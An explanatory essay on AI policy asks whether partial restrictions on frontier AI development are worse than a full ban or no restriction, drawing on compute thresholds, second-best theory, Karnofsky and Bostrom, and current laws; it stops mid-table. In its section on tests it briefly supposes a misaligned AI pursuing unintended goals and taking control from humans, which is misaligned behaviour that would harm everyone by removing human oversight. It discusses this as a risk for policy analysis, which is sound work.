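# Are partial restrictions on AI development worse than a full ban or no restriction?

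## What exactly is being compared?

Some people who want artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe think that stopping only some of its development would be worse than stopping all of it or none of it. A rule that binds one company, country or kind of work leaves others free to continue, and they may be less careful than those that stopped. Such arguments came up repeatedly in an online debate in 2023. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate soon afterwards. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would make matters better or worse.

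By early 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were putting a similar condition on any slowdown. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the office of Bernie Sanders, a US senator who campaigns for limits on AI, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries also did. These remarks are weak evidence about what a partial halt would do, because a chief executive could just as easily state such a condition without wanting to stop.

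### What a rule can take hold of

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Its developer (the company, state body or group that trains it) starts with a program full of adjustable numbers. Computer chips then process huge quantities of text and other data, changing the numbers slightly at each step to improve the output. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025 that came close to the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a four with 24 zeros after it), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

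Work at or above that scale requires scarce, expensive equipment. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, the news page of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures what goes into AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Part of that spending goes to answering customers' requests, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. Few developers can afford this much computing power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* counts five laboratories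 at the frontier in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence laboratory, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

This dependence on hardware gives a lawmaker something to hold. Anyone can copy an idea or a finished model at almost no cost; nobody can copy a building full of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute governable:

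- outsiders can detect a large training site, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity;
- a seller or a state can keep chips from a particular user;
- inspectors can count chips and operations;
- a small number of firms dominate the supply chain.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is extremely concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They also cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Using public sources, researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Regulators restricting compute would therefore start with good but incomplete information about who makes and owns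 the chips.

Such a rule usually applies above a threshold of compute, revenue or capability. Compute is the most common choice, and one practical reason, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. To convert a compute threshold into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations by the speed at which the chips actually run, which gives chip-hours, and multiply by the hourly rent. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour and gets a quarter of their peak speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, or nearly seven weeks on 1,000 chips, and costs a little over $2 million, which a small company could afford. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs more than $2 billion, which only the richest organisations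 could afford.

Any fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that this threshold is fixed while the compute behind frontier systems doubles about every six months. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it is also risky, because training methods improve too. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year, so a model below the threshold can soon do what once took a model well above it. *The California Report* concludes that compute works best, if lawmakers use it at all, as an easy first filter for picking out developers for closer scrutiny.

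### The three options

A full ban prohibits every developer, including states, from developing AI beyond a stated level. It can still allow the AI that people already use. No restriction means that no law deals specifically with AI development. General law still applies, so someone injured by a faulty AI product can sue under product liability. The world in 2026 is between these extremes, since the European Union has its AI Act but no treaty bans the development of any kind of AI.

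A partial restriction falls between a full ban and no restriction. It is any limit on AI development that leaves out some developers, places, activities or periods, or that is too weak to stop what it targets. Some partial restrictions are also selective, meaning they treat developers differently, by their wording or in their effect. A law that exempts companies below a certain revenue is selective by its wording. A safety audit with the same fee for everyone is selective in its effect, since the fee takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A pause is a halt to some or all frontier development that is intended to be temporary, and it can be full or partial.

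Under the clause about weakness, a worldwide ban that nobody enforces counts as a partial restriction. It would be unfair to compare a perfectly enforced treaty with a poorly enforced national law and attribute the whole difference to the treaty's scope.

### Five ways to be partial

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave an early list of half-measures in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He favoured a worldwide pause in principle but feared that campaigning for one would instead produce a "partial pause". He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The half-measures he listed, and those that have come up since, differ in what they leave out.

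Some partial restrictions cover only some developers. Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to pausing if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Such a policy binds only the company that adopts it. A law could also bind every private company but exempt the armed forces, which could then carry out the same research.

Other restrictions apply in only one country. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would outlaw, within the United States, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It leaves the rest of the world to later agreements and export controls.

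A restriction can also cover one activity and leave related ones alone. A bill Sanders introduced in March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on the dangers of AI, but developers could keep training models in existing ones. Karnofsky's examples include a ban on releasing models but not on training them, and a ban on large training runs but not on improving methods. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only some $500 million of it on the final runs that produced its released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. They put the share spent on final runs at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The shares of actual operations will differ from these shares of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently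 than final runs do. Even so, a threshold that counts only the operations in each final run would miss much of the work that improves the next model.

A restriction can also be limited in time. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of a debate that year could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month halt, although many participants had signed the letter. One objection was that companies would need about that long to prepare their next big model anyway. Several participants preferred to delay the pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study, though nobody knows how to recognise that moment.

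Finally, a measure can cover the right people but require too little of them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process as voluntary. Karnofsky worries that cautious people will obey rules that rely on the honour system and leave AI development to those who are less cautious.

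Most real proposals, including those called full bans, are partial in more than one of these ways. One of the strictest in print is the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, ruling out a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision and smaller runs without it. Existing models could stay in use, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving car software. The treaty would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures against states that stay outside. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a compute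 limit for outright prohibition, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

A gap in a restriction defeats it only if someone can use the gap to reach the forbidden result. By this standard, exempting self-driving software is probably harmless. Exempting research into better training methods is a serious problem, because better methods let a small, permitted training run achieve what would otherwise take a large, prohibited one. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict that research too.

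Partial restrictions also need to be judged separately from one another. Karnofsky imagined two American halts to large training runs, both weakly enforced at first and neither limiting hardware or better methods. He thought a moratorium would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support and meant to keep it until science could put bounds on the risk. He thought it would be bad to impose a halt through executive orders that the next president would probably reverse. Because the two halts leave out much the same things, he based his verdict on how long each would last and on what a serious American law would signal to other countries. He had little confidence in either judgement.

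### Four tests

Whether one option is worse than another depends on the criterion, and the people in this dispute care about different things. Four tests cover most of those concerns.

Risk of catastrophe is the chance that AI does harm on the scale of a civilisation. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might take control from humans, or people might use AI to make biological weapons. Estimates of the risk are personal judgements and vary enormously. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced systems soon and stayed on their 2023 course. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

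Judging the policies by the distribution of power means comparing who would control the strongest AI systems and who could hold those people to account. Scher and colleagues concede that the chip registers and researcher monitoring in their proposed treaty would give governments tools that an authoritarian could abuse. They answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten individuals would control a superintelligence.

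Competition and prices are a narrower matter than power. They cover whether a new company can enter the market, how many suppliers a buyer can choose from, and what the buyer pays. The answer here can differ from the answer on power, because five companies might compete hard enough to keep AI cheap while each grows too strong for most governments to control.

The last test is which benefits people lose, or get later than they could have. *Pause For Thought* compares strict AI regulation with American drug approval, which keeps medicines safe but, in the author's view, causes many deaths through delay. The same essay puts the chance of ruin or steep decline within a century at more than 50% if AI never arrives, so its author counts a way to avoid other disasters among the lost benefits. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that if a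 pause stopped only recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever better AI, laboratories could move their people and chips to biology or materials science, and benefits might rise for a while before falling behind what unrestricted development would have brought. That depends on companies choosing to use the freed resources this way, which a pause alone would not require.

The same rule can rank first on one test and last on another. Scher and colleagues judge that their proposed treaty does best on catastrophe, because it would stop the race to superintelligence everywhere. It does worst of the three options on benefits, because it would give up useful new general models for what could be decades, a loss they acknowledge. Two readers who agree on how the treaty would work will still disagree about whether to accept that loss if one thinks catastrophe is likely and the other thinks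 it is remote. A partial restriction will usually fall between the other two options on benefits, because it stops only some useful work, so the case that it is worse than both has to rest mainly on the other tests.

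## Why might a half-measure be worse than both extremes?

A half-measure can be worse than both extremes only if stopping some dangerous AI work makes the rest more dangerous. If a rule stopped half of the world's dangerous AI work and left the other half unchanged, the risk of catastrophe would lie between the risk under a full ban and the risk with no restriction.

A partial restriction can be worse than both extremes because developers compete. If a law stops a company that tests its models thoroughly, the company's customers, investors and researchers may move to a rival that tests less, and the rival may go on to build the most capable model. With no restriction, the careful company would have kept its place, and a full ban that worked would have stopped the rival too. A partial restriction can also concentrate power, because a rule that only rich companies can afford to obey may leave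 fewer companies in control than either extreme would.

Driving some restricted work to less responsible developers makes a partial restriction worse than no restriction only if the move causes more harm than the restriction prevents. A law that ends ninety dangerous projects and drives ten abroad may still leave the world safer.

### The theorem of the second best

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They knew that perfectly competitive markets would use resources efficiently under strict conditions, which real markets never meet. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that getting as close as possible to those conditions is not always the best policy for governments. Their article appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*, according to *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025).

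The best outcome requires several conditions to hold together. When one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others might not help and may do harm. Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

The mathematics is set out by Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Let F be the thing to maximise, such as a community's welfare, and let G = 0 describe what the economy is able to produce. Both depend on the quantities of n goods. Write Fᵢ for the welfare that a little more of good i adds, and Gᵢ for the productive capacity it uses up. At the best point, every good i satisfies

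Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

where good n serves as the common yardstick. The rate at which people would willingly swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose that a tax nobody can remove breaks this condition for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ equals k times G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. Solving the problem again with this added constraint puts a correction factor on the right-hand side of the conditions for the other goods. The factor equals 1 only in special cases. The best arrangement still available therefore usually breaks the ideal rule in markets that had nothing wrong with them.

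Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, describes an economy with three equally important goods. One carries a 100% tax that the government cannot change, and another carries a tax that the government is considering abolishing. Having neither tax would be ideal, but while the first remains, abolishing the second makes the community worse off if its rate is anywhere up to 61%. The best rate for the second tax is about 26%. The fixed tax drives people away from the first good and towards the other two, and taxing one of those shifts some purchases back to the first.

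Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in passing that their result covers all problems of maximisation, and Wiens argues that it can therefore apply outside economics, wherever people must trade off several aims. He borrows an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which a buyer wants a new silver Rolls-Royce but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford matches the ideal in two of three respects, yet the buyer may prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which matches it in none.

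A full ban on AI development binds careful companies, careless companies and armed forces, and it may cover chips and training methods as well as training runs. If lawmakers have to leave one of these out, a rule that covers all the others is not necessarily the next best option. Someone who wants a full ban therefore can't assume that every step towards one is an improvement.

An opponent of partial AI rules cannot use the theorem to defend having no rules either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who know very little should follow the ideal rule in whichever market they control. Lipsey answers that Ng's own assumptions imply that they should instead leave every policy as it is. He then rejects one of those assumptions and concludes that there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including the status quo.

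Ng assumed that a graph of welfare against the strength of a single policy is concave, like a dome, with each further step away from the top doing more damage than the last. If so, a half-measure can't be worse than both extremes, because no point in the middle of such a curve is lower than both ends. Lipsey objects that the curve can't keep this shape when it shows the welfare of a whole community, because a high enough tax on peanuts would then reduce everyone's welfare to zero. The curve must flatten out somewhere, and it may bend several times, so it could be lower in the middle than at both ends. Whether this is true of restrictions on AI has to be shown with facts about AI.

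Some economists doubt that the theorem is useful for policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, says it may be useful for blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of public issues. Lipsey agrees that the theorem yields no general recipe, but points out that economists who know enough about a particular case can still answer narrower questions, such as where to put a bridge to reduce traffic jams the most. For AI, a narrower question would be how a particular rule affects the risk of catastrophe.

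### Karnofsky's partial pause

Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay is the clearest early statement of this worry about AI. He first described the pause he would choose if everyone shared his views. Governments everywhere would stop general improvements in AI beyond the best models of the day. They would also stop research into methods that could contribute significantly to such improvements, and production of more hardware for large training runs. The pause would end when it was clear how to advance AI a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before the risk rose above that level. He thought this cycle of pauses and small advances might reasonably last for decades.

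He wanted to stop immediately for two main reasons. Researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models, and he found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger model would be dangerous. Even a model that seemed safe when its developer finished it might become dangerous later if someone stole it and improved it.

Karnofsky did not expect to get this pause. One reader replied that a hardware halt of more than ten years would more or less dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, eliminate many jobs and hurt the stock market, so the public would probably not support it. Another reader thought the damage would depend on the details, since chip companies might keep their position by building the monitoring technology a pause would need. If the first reader is right, hardware is the part of the plan politicians are most likely to drop.

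Karnofsky described four things that a campaign for a pause might produce instead:

- Some countries pause, and many researchers move to those that do not.
- A temporary ban covers large training runs but not hardware or methods. When it ends, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused (the problem of overhang), and the international race more intense.
- A law relies on the honour system, so worried people drop out of AI development and protective measures fall further behind.
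- Lawmakers pass nothing, or restrict the wrong thing, and worried people drop out here too.

The last two depend on who leaves the field. Their departure could matter more than the restriction itself if they were doing most of the safety work, but it would matter much less if they had little influence on what their companies built. Karnofsky offered no evidence on this, and it would be hard to get because nobody can observe what a company would have done with different staff.

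He wrote that it was much harder to say whether partial pauses would be good, but he did not conclude that they are worse than nothing. He imagined two American halts, and tentatively judged the moratorium passed by Congress good, even with no sign yet of enforcement abroad, and the halt by executive order bad.

The moratorium Karnofsky favoured has two of the faults on his own list, since it binds only one country and does not restrict hardware or methods. He accepted these gaps because he hoped that the signal to other governments would lead to wider agreement and better enforcement. On this view, a half-measure that would do little good by itself can be worth having for what it leads to. But a half-measure can also make later action harder, and Karnofsky feared that a short, unpopular halt might persuade people that the danger was never real.

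He was more confident about responsible scaling policies. He argued that people who disagree about the risks could still agree on a company's conditional promise to pause, and that governments could later build stricter laws on it. He also thought it wrong to oppose an improvement just because others might mistake it for a full solution. His ties to Anthropic and OpenAI are most relevant here, because these policies let companies keep developing AI until they find a danger.

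### Bostrom's list

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. The paper leans towards developing superintelligence fairly soon. It considers only the interests of people alive now, who will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously, and on that basis it often accepts a high risk of disaster. Critics object that most people also care about what happens after they die. Most of the list, however, doesn't depend on considering only people alive now. For example, someone who cares about future generations also has reason to fear a pause that moves AI work into secret programmes.

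Five of the 14 routes involve a pause with gaps in it:

- Badly designed regulation adds paperwork without reducing the real risks, and compliance crowds out serious safety work.
- The work continues underground, with less scrupulous developers or in less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work from civilian to military hands.
- Countries that signed an international agreement cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict.
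- Hardware and methods keep improving during the pause, and AI then advances explosively when it ends.

Four other problems could arise even from a pause without gaps. It might cause a recession, leaving people gloomy and quicker to fight over what they have. The world would face dangers for longer that more advanced AI might have reduced. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful system of control and push society towards totalitarianism. A pause meant to be brief might also become permanent. These objections apply to a full ban at least as strongly as to a half-measure.

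Campaigning for a pause could do harm whether or not any law passes. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. The campaign might convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify competition between them. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and attitudes might become too polarised for careful policy. AI companies might unite against their critics, play down the risks and give safety researchers less influence.

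The remaining danger is that a pause comes too early. People may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. In Bostrom's model, safety research advances fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have the advanced system itself to study, so missing a pause then would be a serious loss.

Bostrom calls these dangers plausible but does not estimate how likely any of them is. He also mentions possible gains, such as a failed campaign still bringing more money for safety research, which might be a more acceptable alternative to pausing. He recommends no particular policy. Some of the pauses he finds more promising are partial ones. A leading company could use up its own lead on extra precautions, or the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres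 are idle. The dangers he lists are therefore a poor guide to how a well-chosen half-measure would turn out.

A reader who supports a pause replied online that the section was mostly straw men. The reader argued that the five routes involving gaps show only that a pause might fail. They said a successful pause would also stop progress in hardware and methods, and would last until the world agreed that it was safe to continue or agreed to take the risk. In response to other points, the reader said that countries control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, that the economy prospered before advanced AI, and that AI companies are already pushing back against safety campaigners. The reader added that people could keep adapting to existing systems, which would remain in use.

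The reader is right that the five routes describe partial restrictions, so they are no argument against a full ban that works. But a campaigner who tries for a full ban may get a partial one. The reader adds that speeding ahead could still be riskier than a pause that fails. That depends on what the failed pause leaves behind. The attempt will have done little harm if everything returns to where it was, but it will have added to the danger if careful developers have stopped and careless ones have not. The campaigner needs to know how likely that second result is.

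### An invented example with two developers

A small calculation with invented numbers makes these comparisons easier to follow.

Suppose there are two developers, one careful and one careless, and one of them will build the leading AI system. If the careful one leads, the risk of disaster is 10%. If the careless one leads, it is 30%. With no restriction, the careful developer leads 70% of the time, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. The table compares this risk with the risk under three partial restrictions and a full ban.

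| Rule | Chance that the careful developer leads | Risk if the careful one leads | Risk if the careless one leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Binds only the careful developer | 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |
| Binds only the careless developer | 95% | 10% | 30% | 11% |
| Binds both and halves each risk | 70% | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| Full ban that fails with probability q | None | – | 30% if the ban fails | 30% × q |

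If nobody can restrict the careless developer, restricting only the careful one moves the world closer to a full ban but raises the risk by ten percentage points. This fits the theorem of the second best: when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse.

A full ban that holds brings no risk from AI in this example, while one that fails leaves only the careless developer at work. If q is the chance that the ban fails, the ban beats having no rule when 30% × q is less than 16%, or when q is below about 53%. The ban must be more reliable to beat the better partial rules. It must fail less than about 37% of the time to beat the rule on the careless developer, and less than about 27% of the time to beat the rule on both developers.

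The rule that restricts only the careful developer is worse than both extremes unless the ban fails more than about 87% of the time. The other two partial rules are never worse than both extremes, because each is better than no rule.

The results also depend on how much safer the rule might make the careful developer. If that developer still led only 20% of the time, greater safety could not make up for the lost lead, because the overall risk would be 24% even if the careful developer were perfectly safe. But if the rule halved the careful developer's risk to 5%, it would be better than no rule as long as that developer still led more than 56% of the time.

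The effect of the rule also depends on how much riskier the careless developer is. If the careless developer carried a risk of 12% instead of 30%, the rule on the careful one would raise the overall risk only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Someone who thinks all AI companies are about equally dangerous has little reason to worry about which one leads, and more reason to support any rule that slows one of them down.

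A failed ban might still deprive the careless developer of chips and staff, which would slow the work and give others time to intervene. If that cut the risk after a failure to 20%, the ban would be better than no rule unless it failed more than 80% of the time. If secrecy instead made the work more dangerous and raised the risk to 40%, the ban would be better only if it failed less than 40% of the time. These figures leave out the benefits lost under a successful ban, which could change the ranking again for someone who thinks disaster is unlikely.

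The ranking thus depends heavily on whom a rule binds and how often a ban fails, not just on how much AI work the rule stops. Lawmakers have only limited control over whom they bind. A national law mainly reaches companies that work or sell in that country, and a voluntary promise binds only those willing to make it. A voluntary promise is more likely than a national law to bind only careful developers, because careless ones have less reason to sign. A national law could bind either kind, depending on where the careless developers are.

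## Do rules on advanced AI protect the companies already ahead?

A law can change who leads in AI without naming any company, because the same requirement is easier for some developers to meet than others. Critics of AI regulation often predict that it will favour incumbents, the developers already at or near the frontier when a rule takes effect. A rule entrenches incumbents if it gives them a lasting advantage over present or future rivals. The main harms of entrenchment are weaker competition and more concentrated power. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the incumbents are more careful than the companies the rule keeps out.

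Incumbents could gain from fixed compliance costs, from licences that newcomers must obtain, from exemptions for existing models, and from their influence over tests and thresholds. Economists worked out most of this theory decades ago for other industries.

### Why a company might welcome regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can ask the state to subsidize it, control who enters the market, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

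Stigler's explanation starts from the fact that each company has far more at stake in a rule than each customer does. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 300 million people, and three companies share the proceeds. Each company gains $100 million a year, which would pay for a lot of lobbying, while hardly any customer would spend a day fighting over a dollar. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and adds that companies can influence a regulator without bribery, because they know more than it does, hire its former staff, and help decide which questions it takes up. When rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated firms, economists call it regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) predicts that AI will be especially prone to capture, because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it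 than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Incumbents did not always win in Stigler's own data. He studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier loads, so another organised group could defeat the railways.

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a large company and its smaller rivals all sell at $10, which just covers the rivals' costs. A new product standard adds $2 to the rivals' cost per unit but only $0.50 to the large company's. If the market price rises to $12, the large company earns $1.50 more on every unit. Unless its sales fall a lot, it comes out ahead even if every rival stays in business.

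A yearly audit costs the same however much a company sells. It doesn't raise a small AI developer's cost of serving one more customer, so it gives the developer no immediate reason to charge more. Incumbents benefit from such a fixed cost mainly when it drives rivals out or discourages new ones from starting.

Companies that hope to gain from a rule often have allies with better motives. Bruce Yandle described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers. A bootlegger's support doesn't settle whether a law is good, since a Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness while enriching bootleggers, but it is a reason to check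 whom the law burdens and how much.

### What a $10 million audit does to a small developer

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that large laboratories can always afford to comply, and that heavy compliance costs may ensure that only they can. The paper does not measure this effect. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose every developer, whatever its size, must pay $10 million a year for a safety audit. The table shows the cost of the audit as a share of revenue, first when the law covers every developer and then when it covers only those with revenue above $500 million.

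| Yearly revenue | Audit's share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share if the law starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without a threshold, the small firm's burden is a thousand times the large firm's. A threshold exempts the small firm, so the heaviest burden falls on companies that have just crossed it.

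The 20% figure probably overstates the harm to a small developer at the frontier. At the prices used earlier for rented chips, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs a little over $200 million. A developer with revenue of $50 million would need investors' money to pay for that, and the audit would add about 5% to the cost of one run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds extra duties, a run costs a little over $20 million, and the same audit would add nearly half. A flat cost therefore does more harm when the compute threshold is low.

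A revenue threshold can discourage developers from growing just past it. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million has to pay $10 million for an audit. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million of revenue to cover that cost, so it earns more by staying just under $500 million than by growing to anything less than about $550 million. This could tempt a slow-growing company to delay a contract until January. It would hardly matter to a developer whose revenue doubles every year, because it would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks.

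The more serious problem for safety is that revenue measures a company's ability to pay but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale yet could train the world's most capable model and stay below the revenue threshold. Lawmakers accept this gap when they use revenue to protect small competitors.

A Townhall column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson suggests product liability as another way to avoid fixed costs. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column at his request, with a few edits from him. It contrasts audits, which a large company absorbs easily, with liability, whose cost depends on what a product does. But liability can favour large companies too. A $1 billion court award would bankrupt a developer with revenue of $50 million, while one with revenue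 of $50 billion could pay it.

### A licence to enter and a cap on capability

A licence and a cap affect competition in nearly opposite ways, but people who accuse AI companies of seeking protection often talk about regulation in general.

A licensing law forbids anyone to train or sell a frontier model without permission. An incumbent has staff to prepare an application, a track record, and income while it waits. A newcomer that spends $20 million a month on staff and chips and waits six months for a decision will have spent $120 million before it can earn anything. The regulator also has a reason to be slow, because the public will blame it for a disaster caused by a newcomer it approved but will rarely notice a good company that never opened. Erickson predicts in a column that federal approval based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop start-ups.

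Abolishing a licence doesn't guarantee competition either. In 1978, Congress began to lift controls on entry to the American airline industry, and several other industries went through similar deregulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that many of these industries then consolidated until a few companies dominated them.

A cap forbids models above a stated level of capability, whoever makes them. Suppose the leader's best model scores 10, a follower's scores 7, and both improve by one point a month. Without a cap, the leader stays three points ahead. With a cap at 10, the leader has to stop immediately and the follower catches up in three months. After that, neither can offer a more capable model, so they have to compete on price, reliability and service. A cap hurts the leader most, so a leader that wanted protection would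 normally prefer a licensing rule.

The leader would still have some advantages under a cap. It has more customers, more chips and a better-known name, and a newcomer could no longer win those customers with a far more capable model. If the law limits compute because capability is hard to measure, a leader with better methods will also get more capability from the permitted compute.

A cap that exempts existing models can work almost like a licence for the companies already above it. If the cap in the example were 8 and companies could keep selling existing models, the leader would keep its model at 10 while every rival had to stop at 8. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would likewise exempt existing models but forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If better methods kept cutting the necessary operations to a third each year, as in the past, a newcomer would need a little over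 four years to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while staying within that limit. It would take longer under the treaty, which would also restrict research into better methods.

The EU's AI Act contains a much milder exemption. Developers that had a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, while later models have had to comply from the start. This helps incumbents little, because they keep releasing new models, which get no extra time. Exempting existing models would help them more if the law also barred everyone from building better ones.

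### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Four laws deal directly with frontier models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None limits how capable a model can be or requires a developer to get official approval before training one.

The three American laws share most of their design. California's came first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the rules by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. A start-up that has sold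 a minority stake to a large company would usually still count as small.

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for testing for catastrophic risks and responding to them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Legislators wrote in the statute that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation.

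New York's law originally identified large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill's obligations were broad and not specific enough. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's financial regulator will have wide power to write further rules, which could make compliance more expensive.

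| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Who has lighter duties or none | Main recurring work | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, at any revenue | Developers of smaller general-purpose models; military work and pure research are outside the Act | Testing models, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
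| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers below the revenue line | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
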